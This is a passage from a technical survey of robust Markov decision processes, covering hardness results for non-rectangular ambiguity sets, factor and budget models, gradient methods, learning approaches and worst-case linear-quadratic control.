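An agent that always goes left at A reaches B only under kernel 1, so it can safely go right there. An agent that tosses a coin at A may reach B under either kernel, and then no choice at B is safe under both. If the agent goes left with probability $a$ at A and $b$ at B, its expected costs under the two kernels add up to

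$$w + ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

This equals $w$ only if the agent goes left at one point and right at the other, both with certainty. The worst-case cost over all stages is at least the average of the two kernels' totals, so it equals half the sum of the numbers only if the agent never randomises and the two totals are equal, which again requires an equal division of the numbers.

Earlier proofs, including one that Li credits to Yann Le Tallec's 2007 thesis, used a list of kernels that grows with the problem. Li uses only two, but the theorem covers only the exact optimum. Flipping a fair coin at every decision point gives a cost only a quarter per stage above half the total. This gap is negligible when the numbers are large, which is the only case where set partition is hard.

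Li attributes the difficulty to requiring nature to commit to one kernel in advance. If nature may choose again in every state, planning takes polynomial time for any compact convex set, given a fast way to find a hyperplane that separates the set from any kernel outside it.

### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that approximation can be hard too. Their proof starts from *3-SAT*, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause gives conditions on three of the variables, for instance that $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true, and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

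The robust MDP has one kernel for each clause. Under a clause's kernel, the process moves from the start to that clause's state, where the agent picks one of the clause's three variables. The process then moves to that variable's state, where the agent answers "true" or "false". If the answer meets the clause's condition on the variable, the agent incurs no cost. Otherwise it incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on, for a discounted total of $\gamma^3+\gamma^4+\dots = \gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. A variable has the same state whichever clause led there, so a stationary policy must treat it the same way for every clause.

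If an assignment satisfies all the clauses, the agent can answer according to it and, in each clause, pick a variable whose condition holds. Its cost is 0 under every kernel. If no such assignment exists, any policy still defines an assignment in which a variable is true if the policy answers "true" with probability above one half. This assignment fails some clause, so the policy gives the wrong answer at least half the time for each of that clause's variables. Nature selects the kernel for that clause, and the expected cost is at least $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$.

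The best worst-case cost is therefore either 0 or at least $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. An algorithm that always found a policy within some smaller ε of the optimum would solve every 3-SAT problem, because one can quickly evaluate the policy it returns to see which case holds. For γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 3.6 and the highest possible cost in the construction is about 7.3. An agent that answers every question by tossing a fair coin also has a worst-case cost of about 3.6. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller gap from the optimum across all these instances than coin tossing does.

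This is a much stronger result about approximation than Li's proof gives, and it contradicts earlier claims that gradient descent solves such problems efficiently. But the number of kernels grows with the number of clauses, and neither proof shows whether rough approximation is hard with only two kernels.

### When costs are uncertain as well

Uncertainty over sa-rectangular transitions and uncertainty over a finite list of cost functions are each easy to handle alone. In their second hardness result, Kitamura and colleagues show that combining the two makes finding an ε-optimal policy NP-hard for any ε below $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$, which is about 0.37 when γ = 0.9 and the cost per step is at most 1.

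The proof moves the clauses from the transitions into the costs. Nature chooses both the clause state that follows the start and a cost function from a list with one entry per clause. The cost function for a clause assigns a cost of 1 per step for a wrong answer to that clause and $1/(2-\gamma)$ for a right one. It also assigns $1/(2-\gamma)$ to the clause's own state and 0 to the other clause states. The cost in the clause's own state is just large enough that nature does the most damage by sending the agent to the clause whose cost function it chose. The two choices therefore match, as in the first construction, although the set allows any combination.

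In some problems, a policy must keep several quantities, such as fuel use and wear, below given limits even in the worst case. Kitamura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard, even when the set of transition models is sa-rectangular.

If nature can choose rewards and transitions jointly, evaluation can be hard even for a convex s-rectangular set. Grand-Clément presents a proof that OpenAI's ChatGPT found. It uses *cliques*, which are groups of vertices in a network that are all linked to one another. Nature chooses a probability distribution over the vertices, and the process moves to a vertex drawn from it. The reward for landing on a vertex is minus the probability that a second vertex, drawn from the same distribution, is linked to it, so the expected reward is minus the probability that two independent draws are linked.

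Nature can minimize this by spreading its probability evenly over a largest clique. If that clique has ω members, two draws are different members with probability $1-1/\omega$, and by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, no distribution gives a lower return. The worst-case return is therefore $-1+1/\omega$. Computing it gives the size of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to find. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, planning is tractable under the same assumptions about the set.

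### Policies with memory

The proofs by Li and by Kitamura and colleagues show only that the best policy without memory is hard to find. Their hard instances become easy for an agent that can remember. In Li's construction, the result of the first choice reveals which kernel nature picked, and the agent can then avoid every later cost. In the 3-SAT construction, an agent that remembers the clause it came from can answer "true" for one clause and "false" for another, and so incurs no cost.

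Li leaves out policies with memory because the space needed to store one can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Grand-Clément proves that a policy can come within any ε of the best guarantee by using memory for a limited number of steps and following a fixed rule from then on, because discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. Storing such a policy can still be impractical. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires memory for 44 steps, and by then even a problem with two states and two actions has more than 10²⁶ possible histories.

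Allowing policies to use memory does not remove the hardness in general. Grand-Clément's notes state that finding the best guarantee over two kernels is NP-hard for policies with memory too, although Li's two constructions cannot prove this. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) also includes such policies in a hardness theorem for sets that limit the number of states in which nature may deviate from the nominal model. However, Kitamura and colleagues note that the proof is not publicly available.

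### Averaging over two models is hard too

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with the worst case. Consider a Bayesian agent that gives probability one half to each of two kernels and wants the highest average return,

$$\max_\pi\; \tfrac12 R(\pi,P_1) + \tfrac12 R(\pi,P_2).$$

This is called a *multi-model MDP*. Grand-Clément reports that solving one is NP-hard in general, even if the agent can use its whole history, and remains NP-hard when the number of steps is finite.

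The kernel is drawn once for the whole process, so the agent cannot plan with the average kernel. The agent learns about the true kernel from every transition, and the best action depends on what it has learned. With $K$ kernels, the agent must track $K$ continuous weights, which Li considers the main source of difficulty in these problems. If the models differ only in their rewards, the agent learns nothing from transitions about which model is true. An agent that observes only states and actions can then average the rewards and solve an ordinary MDP.

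When the agent has memory and the list of kernels is finite, the best guarantee equals the best average return a Bayesian can earn under the least favourable prior. The agent can toss a coin once, at the start, and follow one of two policies from then on, which averages the returns of those policies under every kernel. (A stationary policy cannot do this, because it would have to toss the coin again on every visit to a state.) The combinations of returns that the agent can achieve therefore form a convex set, so the minimax theorem applies. In the earlier lever machine with two possible wirings, for example, the best guarantee of 4.29 is also the most a Bayesian could earn on average if a fair coin had set the wiring once and for all.

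Planning is already hard for a Bayesian agent with a single prior on two kernels, so replacing that prior with a set of priors does not make an easy planning problem hard. It can make evaluation harder, however. A Bayesian with a finite list of kernels can evaluate a stationary policy by averaging its returns across them, whereas the Hamiltonian cycle proof depends on searching an infinite set for the worst kernel.

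### Solutions that are awkward to describe

Planning with unstructured sets also loses some convenient properties of ordinary MDPs, such as the existence of a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. The earlier example with the bet has no such policy, and Grand-Clément shows that memory does not help.

The loss occurs only when the starting state is random. For any set, some policy with memory is optimal from every individual state, because the agent can remember where it started and follow the best policy for that state. With a random start, nature must choose one kernel for all the possible starting states, which is why the agent in the example plans to accept the bet half the time. If it then learns that it is in state 2 and plans again, it will want to decline.

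A state may also have no unique worst-case value. Several kernels can give a policy the same lowest return from the start but assign different values to a state that the process never visits. For a rectangular set, the Bellman equation gives the values under a kernel that is worst in every state, but an unstructured set may contain no such kernel.

Optimal policies can also require irrational probabilities. In the earlier example with two keys, an agent that tries key 1 with probability $x$ has a value of $2x/(1+x)$ if key 1 works and $4(1-x)/(2-x)$ if key 2 works. The first expression rises with $x$ and the second falls, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives $x^2+2x-2=0$, whose solution between 0 and 1 is $\sqrt3-1$. According to Grand-Clément's notes, for every degree $d$ there are simple robust MDPs with rational inputs whose optimal stationary policies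 require algebraic numbers of that degree.

An algorithm therefore cannot in general write an optimal policy as a list of fractions and must approximate it. The need to approximate does not make planning intractable, because the set in the key example is s-rectangular, and value iteration finds its solution to any desired accuracy.

### What the proofs leave open

None of these proofs shows that typical instances are hard. Their instances encode puzzles by design and look little like a set estimated from data. A statistician with a few hundred observed transitions has no obvious reason to require that the probabilities entering each state sum to one, or to include one kernel for each clause of a logical formula.

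The theorem of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem also does not rule out methods that are slow in the worst case but often fast enough, or some that are only moderately accurate. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* restates the theorem but still aims to solve the evaluation problem to global optimality.

The hardness proof by Wiesemann and colleagues does not apply to a set with one overall budget for nature's deviations. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) examines the MDP used in that proof, which has a single action and transition probabilities that depend on unknown numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and a very large reward helps force nature to choose values close to 0 or 1. Evaluating the policy therefore amounts to deciding whether the inequalities have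 a solution in zeros and ones, which is hard when there are many inequalities. With an overall budget, the only constraint is a limit on the sum of the numbers, and the question becomes trivial.

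## Sets with partial structure, and approximate methods

Many realistic ambiguity sets are not rectangular but are still much simpler than the sets in the hardness proofs. For example, a few shared causes may drive all the transitions, or the number of deviations from the nominal model may be limited. Some of these structures make planning nearly as easy as it is with a rectangular set. For other sets, the agent can improve a policy in small steps or replace the set with a larger rectangular one.

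### Factor models

In a factor model, the same few unknown distributions determine every transition. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write the transition probabilities as

$$P(s,a,s') = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s').$$

Each *factor* $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, nonnegative, and sum to one for each state and action. The ambiguity set is *r-rectangular* if the factors can vary independently, each within its own set. Without that independence, the factored form would not restrict the ambiguity set, because any set can be written that way with one factor for each state-action pair.

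Suppose each step of the factory machine is either low-stress or high-stress. A step is high-stress with probability 0.8 at high speed and 0.4 at medium speed. The probability that the machine breaks is unknown, but it is at most 0.1 in a low-stress step and between 0.3 and 0.9 in a high-stress step. These two unknown probabilities determine the breakdown rates at both speeds, and they could also determine the rates in other states, such as when the machine is worn.

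Planning with such a set is easy if rewards depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément adds one state for each factor. After action $a$ in state $s$, the process moves to factor state $i$ with known probability $u_i(s,a)$, and from there to an ordinary state drawn from $w_i$. Only the factor states have uncertain transitions, and nature chooses each $w_i$ independently, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular and robust value iteration solves it. Each original step becomes two steps, as in a turn-based game, so the discount factor becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

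Grand-Clément also proves that the links between transitions then have no effect on the guarantee. For any values of the next states, the worst choice of a factor is the one with the lowest expected value, and it is worst for every state and action that uses the factor. For the machine, nature picks 0.1 and 0.9, which gives breakdown rates of 0.74 at high speed and 0.42 at medium speed. Both rates are then at their maximum, so letting nature choose them separately would not make the worst case worse. Goyal and Grand-Clément found in two numerical examples that their factor sets led to less cautious policies than s-rectangular sets. The links cannot explain this, so the difference must come from the size of the rectangular sets in the comparison.

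The construction fails if rewards depend on the next state. A factor state does not record where the process came from, so it cannot determine such a reward. Recording the origin would require a separate copy of the factor for each origin, and nature could then choose differently for each copy.

In this case, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with one factor. Grand-Clément adapts the earlier clique proof to known rewards. Every step now draws a new vertex from nature's distribution over the vertices, and the reward is 1 if the new vertex has no link to the previous one and 0 if it does. With γ = 0.5 and a start outside the network, the worst-case return is 1/ω by the same theorem as before, so computing it gives ω, the size of the largest clique. The original claims that r-rectangular sets are tractable therefore hold only for rewards that do not depend on the next state, as in Goyal and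 Grand-Clément's model.

With such rewards, memory can also help. In an example from the notes with two states, one factor and γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33, while a policy that uses the state reached after the first step as evidence about nature's choice guarantees −2.66.

### Limits on the number of deviations

A rectangular set lets nature choose the worst probabilities in every state at once, which may be very unlikely. The "lightning does not strike twice" model instead limits nature to $K$ deviations from the nominal kernel $\hat P$ along any path. In the version that is easy to solve, the agent sees each deviation once it has happened. It then needs to track only one number besides the state, the number $b$ of deviations that nature has left. The equation for the best guarantee is

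$$v_b(s) = \max_a \min\Big\{ \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,a,s')\,[r + \gamma v_b(s')],\;\; \min_{P_{sa}\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,[r + \gamma v_{b-1}(s')] \Big\}.$$

Here $r$ stands for $r(s,a,s')$. The first expression in braces is the value if nature keeps the nominal probabilities, and the second is the value if it uses a deviation. When $b=0$, only the first expression applies. The number of states grows by a factor of $K+1$.

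In the machine example with γ = 0.5, the nominal breakdown probability is 0.4, and a deviation can raise it to at most 0.6. With no deviations left, a working machine is worth 10 and a broken one 0. With one left, nature uses it immediately, and a working machine is worth 7 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0) = 9. This value falls to 8.65 with two deviations, 8.53 with three and 8.46 with no limit. The best action can also depend on the number of deviations left. If a deviation can raise the breakdown probability to 0.8, the owner should run the machine gently while nature has two deviations left, but hard once it has none.

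A *k-rectangular* set generalises this idea to problems with a fixed number of steps in which the process visits each state at most once. Nature's past choices can limit its options in the remaining states. The set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, those choices can leave nature with at most $k$ different sets of options. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because past choices never restrict later ones, and a budget of $K$ deviations has $k=K+1$. The agent tracks which of the $k$ sets applies, so the enlarged problem has at most $k$ times as many states.

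For some simple sets, $k$ is very large. For example, if nature must choose from one of $l$ rectangular sets, the agent has to track which of them are still compatible with nature's choices. There can be up to $2^l-1$ combinations, or about a million for $l=20$.

Grand-Clément's main reservation is that these methods assume the agent sees the probabilities nature used, whereas normally it sees only the next state. An owner whose machine has just broken cannot tell whether the probability of a breakdown was 0.4 or 0.6, and so cannot keep the counter.

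### One budget for the whole kernel

A single limit on the total deviation from the nominal kernel $\hat P$ links all the states, but in a very regular way. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures the deviation by an $L_p$ norm, which is the sum of absolute differences for $p=1$ and Euclidean distance for $p=2$. Nature can choose any kernel within distance β of $\hat P$.

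Nature can first divide the budget, giving each state-action pair an amount $b(s,a)$, and then choose the worst transitions within these amounts. Once the amounts are fixed, the set is sa-rectangular. The whole set is the union of these rectangular sets over all possible divisions of the budget. Within each of them, nature always wants to move probability from states with high values to states with low ones, so the best direction is the same for every state and action. The worst kernel therefore has the form

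$$P(s,a,s') = \hat P(s,a,s') - b(s,a)\,k(s'),$$

where the entries of $k$ sum to zero. With 100 states and 10 actions, nature's choice shrinks from 100,000 numbers to 1,100.

A standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after such a change then gives the worst-case return of a policy from quantities that depend only on the nominal model:

$$\hat J - \gamma \max_{b,k} \frac{\big(\sum_{s'} k(s')\hat v(s')\big)\big(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,b(s,a)\big)}{1+\gamma \sum_{s'} k(s')\,v_b(s')}.$$

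Here $\hat J$ and $\hat v$ are the policy's nominal return and values, and $d(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The function $v_b$ gives the values the policy would have if $b$ were the reward. The numerator is large if nature uses its budget in states the agent visits often and moves probability away from valuable states. The denominator accounts for how these changes affect which states the agent visits.

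Kumar and colleagues find the maximum by bisection. They guess how much nature can reduce the return, test whether the true reduction is larger or smaller, and halve the interval. For $p=2$, each test requires maximising a quadratic function over vectors with no negative entries, which they approximate using eigenvectors. The approximation can miss the worst case, so the computed return may be higher than the policy can guarantee. In their experiments, this method did much better than random sampling in the same time. A general-purpose local optimiser did slightly better still on average, but sometimes got stuck at bad solutions.

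The case $p=1$ is easier. For a fixed $k$, the expression is a ratio of two linear functions of $b$, so it is largest when the whole budget goes to a single state-action pair. By the same argument, nature only needs to move probability from one next state to another. The number of candidates is at most the number of state-action pairs times the number of pairs of next states, so the agent can check them all. The conference version, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), presents a polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for this case.

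The formula assumes that β is small enough for every kernel within the budget to have valid probabilities. If the nominal model gives even one transition zero probability, no positive β is small enough, because some kernels within the budget would give that transition a negative probability. This is a serious restriction because planning problems often include impossible transitions.

### Improving the policy in small steps

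An agent that can find the worst kernel for any given policy can try to improve the policy gradually. *Projected subgradient descent* repeats the update

$$\pi_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}(\pi_t - \eta\, g_t),$$

where η is a small step size and $g_t$ is the gradient of the policy's expected cost under a worst model. If several models tie for worst, $g_t$ can be any weighted average of their gradients. The projection turns the result back into a policy by finding the nearest one whose action probabilities are valid. The method needs no structure in the set, so it applies, for example, to a finite list of kernels.

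The expected cost is not a convex function of the policy, so descent might stop at a policy that is only locally best. But in an ordinary MDP where the process can start in any state, every policy with no improving direction is optimal. Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik claimed in 2023 that the same is true for robust MDPs with any compact set of kernels, and a 2025 paper by Toshinori Kitamura and other coauthors made a similar claim. In 2026 Kitamura and colleagues showed both claims are wrong.

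Their counterexample has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, a third state C, and two deterministic kernels. Each visit to C incurs a cost of 1, and γ is 0.9. The process starts in state 1 or 2 with probability 0.45 each, and in C with probability 0.1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel 1, state 1 | stay in 1 | go to C |
| Kernel 1, state 2 | go to 1 | stay in 2 |
| Kernel 2, state 1 | go to 2 | stay in 1 |
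| Kernel 2, state 2 | stay in 2 | go to C |

From C, the process goes to state 2 under kernel 1 and to state 1 under kernel 2. An agent that always takes action 1 never enters C after the start, so its cost is 0.1. An agent that always takes action 2 also enters C once from one of the two states, and its cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 under either kernel.

Suppose the second agent starts taking action 1 in state 2 with a small probability $x$. Under kernel 1, the process previously stayed safely in state 2, but now it sometimes moves to state 1, where action 2 leads to C. The expected cost rises by about $7.33x$. The same change in state 1 raises the cost by the same amount under kernel 2, and changing both states equally raises it by about $7.29x$ under both kernels. So every small change raises the worst-case cost, although a complete switch to action 1 would cut the cost by four fifths.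 Kitamura and colleagues prove that if descent starts from this policy with a small step size η, no action probability ever moves by more than 3η.

The proof in the 2025 paper failed because of ties. It treated a minimum over the separate gradients as equal to a minimum over their averages. Each kernel on its own has an improving direction, towards action 1 in state 1 for kernel 1 and in state 2 for kernel 2, but some averages of the two gradients have none. The 3-SAT result implies that, unless P = NP, no corrected proof can restore a polynomial bound on the number of steps for all finite lists of kernels. The correction also affects Kumar and colleagues' proof that gradient steps lead to a nearly optimal policy under a single budget, because that proof relied on the 2023 claim. Their method of evaluating a policy does not depend on that claim.

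Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions, each of which is enough for the method to succeed if the process can start in any state:

- For every policy, only one transition kernel is worst. Several cost functions may tie.
- For every policy, one of the worst models assigns each state-action pair at least as high an expected future cost as any other worst model does.

The first condition holds whenever only the costs are uncertain. The second holds for sa-rectangular sets, and for r-rectangular sets if the costs do not depend on the next state. Under the second condition, an action that looks better under this one model also looks better under all the models that tie with it, so their gradients cannot cancel.

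The method then needs a number of steps at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to come within ε of the optimum, but the bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$. For γ = 0.9 that factor alone is $10^{18}$, so the theorem is of little use for predicting how long the method takes in practice.

An agent can also create a unique worst kernel by charging nature for deviating. Nature then maximises

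$$J_P(\pi) - \frac{\tau}{2}\,\|P-\hat P\|^2,$$

where $J_P(\pi)$ is the expected cost of policy π under kernel $P$. If the set is convex and τ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the cost, and this expression has a single maximum even if the set is not rectangular. Descent then finds a nearly optimal policy for the penalised problem. If the highest penalised cost of that policy is $M$, its cost under any kernel in the set is at most $M + \frac{\tau}{2}\|P-\hat P\|^2$. This guarantee is strong near the nominal model and weakens with distance, and a larger τ makes it weaken faster.

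Neither condition covers s-rectangular sets in general. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that descent works for them as well. Value iteration already solves those problems, so the lack of a proof matters less than it otherwise would.

### Learning instead of planning

Much of the difficulty disappears if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies an agent that can use its whole history, while nature chooses one kernel at the start and keeps it. Let $g(P)$ be the highest long-run average reward that any policy can earn under kernel $P$. The agent's *regret* after $T$ steps is $T\,g(P)$ minus the total reward it has earned, which compares it with an agent that knew the kernel from the start.

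Suppose a learning algorithm has *sublinear* regret under every kernel $P$ in the set, meaning that its expected regret divided by $T$ tends to zero. Its average reward then tends to $g(P)$ under each $P$, so it guarantees the minimum of $g(P)$ over the set. No policy can guarantee more, because none can earn more than $g(P)$ under $P$. The algorithm is therefore optimal for the robust problem, whatever the shape of the set.

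In the lever machine with two possible wirings, for example, an agent that tosses a coin before each pull earns 0.25 per step on average, since it wins half the time and rewards come only every second step. A learner soon finds the right lever and earns 0.5 per step under either wiring.

Such a learner exists only if mistakes are reversible. In an example from Wang and Si, the agent makes one choice that leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step or a state with a reward of 0, and the kernel determines which choice is right. The agent cannot try again, so under one of the two kernels it loses at least half the possible reward forever. Wang and Si show that a learner does exist if every kernel is *weakly communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other within some group of states, and that the process eventually leaves all the other states for good.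 Existing learning algorithms then suffice, but most of their guarantees hold only with high probability and for a fixed number of steps. Wang and Si therefore restart the algorithm in periods that double in length, which makes the expected regret sublinear.

Average reward is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite time, even a very long period of poor performance. A typical learner has to keep exploring, and its total reward can fall behind the guaranteed average by an amount that grows like $\sqrt T$. Wang and Si reduce this shortfall to a constant. Their agent follows the best policy for the worst kernel in the set while testing whether the data fit that kernel. If the test fails, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current period. But the agent has to know the worst kernel, and finding it in an unstructured set can again require a hard search.

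### Replacing the set with a rectangular one

The simplest way to handle a set that isn't rectangular is to enlarge it until it is. The smallest s-rectangular set containing it includes every combination of the transition probabilities that its members allow in each state, and the smallest sa-rectangular set does the same for each state-action pair. Value iteration on a convex enlargement gives a policy and a guaranteed value. The guarantee also holds for the original set, because the enlargement contains every model in it, but it may be lower than necessary.

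Enlarging the set sometimes does no harm. The links in an r-rectangular set make no difference if rewards don't depend on the next state. In the example where subgradient descent fails, action 1 still has a cost of 0.1 after the set is enlarged, so value iteration finds the best policy.

The loss can be large if conditions that are bad in one state are good in another. Consider a ferry that crosses a strait back and forth and earns 1 for each crossing it completes on time. A steady wind helps it in one direction and hinders it in the other, so it is on time with probability $p$ on the way out and $1-p$ on the way back, where $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. With γ = 0.9 and a first crossing outwards, the worst case is $p = 0.3$, and the return is

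$$\frac{0.3 + 0.9\times 0.7}{1-0.9^2} \approx 4.89.$$

The smallest s-rectangular enlargement also allows a headwind in both directions. The ferry is then on time with probability 0.3 on every crossing, and the guarantee falls by 39% to 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.

A lower figure does no harm if the owner would run the ferry anyway. But if someone offers to hire the ferry for a fixed 0.4 per crossing, which is worth 4, an owner who relies on the enlarged set accepts and gives up about 0.89, or 18%, of the guaranteed value.

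Enlargement can also hide the advantage of one policy over another. In the lever machine, let the left lever succeed with probability $p$ and the right one with $1-p$, again with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. Tossing a fair coin before each pull guarantees 2.37. In the sa-rectangular enlargement, both levers can have a success probability of 0.3 at once, so every policy has the same guarantee of 1.42. Value iteration for sa-rectangular sets may then return the policy that always pulls the left lever, which really does earn only 1.42 if $p = 0.3$. The wider the interval, the larger the loss:

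| Range of $p$ | Guarantee over the original set | Guarantee after sa-rectangular enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 2.37 | 2.13 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.37 | 0 |

The s-rectangular enlargement loses nothing here, because only one state has uncertain transitions.

Kumar and colleagues argue against enlargement by comparing volumes. A ball in ten dimensions fills only about 0.25% of the smallest cube around it, and the share shrinks exponentially with dimension. But volume exaggerates how much enlargement weakens the guarantee. For small deviations, the return changes almost linearly with the kernel, so giving each of $n$ state-action pairs the full Euclidean budget, instead of having them share it, multiplies the worst-case loss relative to the nominal return by at most about $\sqrt n$. For 100 pairs this factor is at most about 10,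 and it approaches 10 only if deviations in all the pairs reduce the return by similar amounts.

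## Linear control with worst-case disturbances

Value iteration stores one number for each state, so it cannot exactly handle a state that varies continuously, such as the position and speed of a drone. But if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, one matrix can describe the values of all states. This often remains true when planning for the worst disturbance, but generally not when planning for errors in the dynamics themselves.

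### The linear-quadratic problem

A linear system moves from one step to the next according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the agent's control and $w_t$ is a random disturbance. The agent knows the matrices $A$ and $B$. It wants to keep the state near zero without using too much control, so it minimises the expected sum, or the long-run average, of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$.

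With a single state variable, write $a$, $b$, $q$ and $r$ for the four matrices. The expected future cost from state $x$ is then $p x^2$ plus a constant, and the Bellman equation reduces to a rule for updating $p$, the *Riccati recursion*:

$$p \leftarrow q + \frac{a^2 p}{1 + p\,b^2/r}.$$

If all four numbers are 1, the recursion starting from zero gives 1, 1.5, 1.6 and converges to 1.618. The best control is $u = -kx$ with gain $k = 0.618$, so the agent removes about 62% of the deviation at each step. With many state variables, $p$ becomes a matrix, and each iteration takes a few matrix multiplications and an inversion.

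The variance of the disturbance does not appear in the recursion. Disturbances that have mean zero and are independent over time raise the cost but leave the best control unchanged. An agent that observes the state perfectly is therefore already robust to errors in the noise distribution, as Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*.

The distribution does matter if the agent sees only noisy measurements, $y_t = C x_t + v_t$. The agent should then apply the same gain to its best estimate of the state. When all the noise is Gaussian, the *Kalman filter* computes this estimate by correcting the previous one in proportion to the difference between the new measurement and its predicted value. Using this filter with the gain is called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. For other noise distributions, the best estimate can be intractable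 to compute. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-hard problem, even for a single step with noise spread uniformly over a region with flat faces.

### Optimal controllers can be fragile

By the 1970s, engineers knew that a continuous-time linear-quadratic controller that sees the whole state has a generous safety margin, keeping the system stable even if the control is only a little over half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. They did not know whether LQG controllers, which estimate the state from noisy measurements, had any such guaranteed margin until Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) showed that they do not.

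Doyle's example has two state variables, one control and one noisy measurement. Let $q$ be the weight on the state in the cost, σ the intensity of the disturbance, and $m$ the ratio of the control's actual strength to its assumed strength. The system can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma})}.$$

A control that is 6% too strong makes the system unstable when $q = \sigma = 1$, and an error of 0.1% is enough when $q = \sigma = 1000$. Engineers had often raised $q$ and $\sigma$ because they believed this made a controller less sensitive.

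### A game against the disturbance

The discovery prompted much work on *H-infinity control*, which drops the assumption that disturbances are random. Nature chooses the whole sequence of disturbances to maximise the agent's cost minus λ times their energy, $\sum_t w_t^2$.

In the scalar problem, suppose the control would bring the state to $y = ax + bu$. Nature then chooses $w$ to maximise $p(y+w)^2 - \lambda w^2$. If λ > $p$, the best choice is $w = py/(\lambda-p)$, which gives a value of $py^2/(1-p/\lambda)$. Nature's move therefore just replaces $p$ with the larger number $p/(1-p/\lambda)$, and the Riccati recursion becomes

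$$p \leftarrow q + \frac{a^2 p}{1 + p\,(b^2/r - 1/\lambda)}.$$

The only new term is $-1/\lambda$, so the robust problem is no harder to solve than the ordinary one. As λ grows, the solution approaches the ordinary controller. For a system that starts at zero, the solution also guarantees that the total cost is at most λ times the disturbance's energy, for any disturbance.

The table shows the result when $a$, $b$, $q$ and $r$ are all 1. The fourth column is the average cost under independent noise with variance 1. The last column is the highest possible ratio of cost to disturbance energy, $1 + 1/k^2$. A long, constant disturbance $w$ approaches this ratio because the state settles at $w/k$ and the control at $-w$.

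| Price λ | $p$ | Gain $k$ | Average cost with random noise | Highest cost per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.62 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| 2 (limit) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A moderate λ gives a good tradeoff here. Setting λ = 4 raises the agent's cost under random noise by 3% and reduces the worst ratio by 24%. Taking λ to its limit raises that cost by 24%, which fits the common complaint that H-infinity controllers are too conservative.

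No controller can guarantee a ratio below 2. With λ = 1.8, the recursion from zero gives 1, 1.69 and 1.97. The last value exceeds λ, so nature gains more from a larger disturbance than it loses to the penalty, and the worst case is infinite. The fixed-point equation still has a solution, $p = 2.08$, which looks reasonable but is meaningless, so the agent must check separately that λ > $p$. In the matrix version, λ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that gives the future cost of a disturbance.

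The game also protects against errors in the model, because an error acts like a disturbance. If the true values of $a$ and $b$ are $1+\delta_a$ and $1+\delta_b$, the error has the same effect as a disturbance $w = \delta_a x + \delta_b u$. The energy of this disturbance is at most $\delta_a^2 + \delta_b^2$ times the cost, and the cost is at most a known multiple of the energy. If the product of these two factors is below 1, the deviations die out. The controller with $k = 1$ therefore tolerates any errors with $\delta_a^2 + \delta_b^2$ below 0.5, but the ordinary controller is guaranteed to do so only when the sum is below 0.28.

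### Risk-sensitive control and nearby models

*Risk-sensitive control* keeps the random noise but penalises high costs more than proportionally. If $J$ is the total cost, the agent minimises

$$2\lambda \log E\big[e^{J/(2\lambda)}\big].$$

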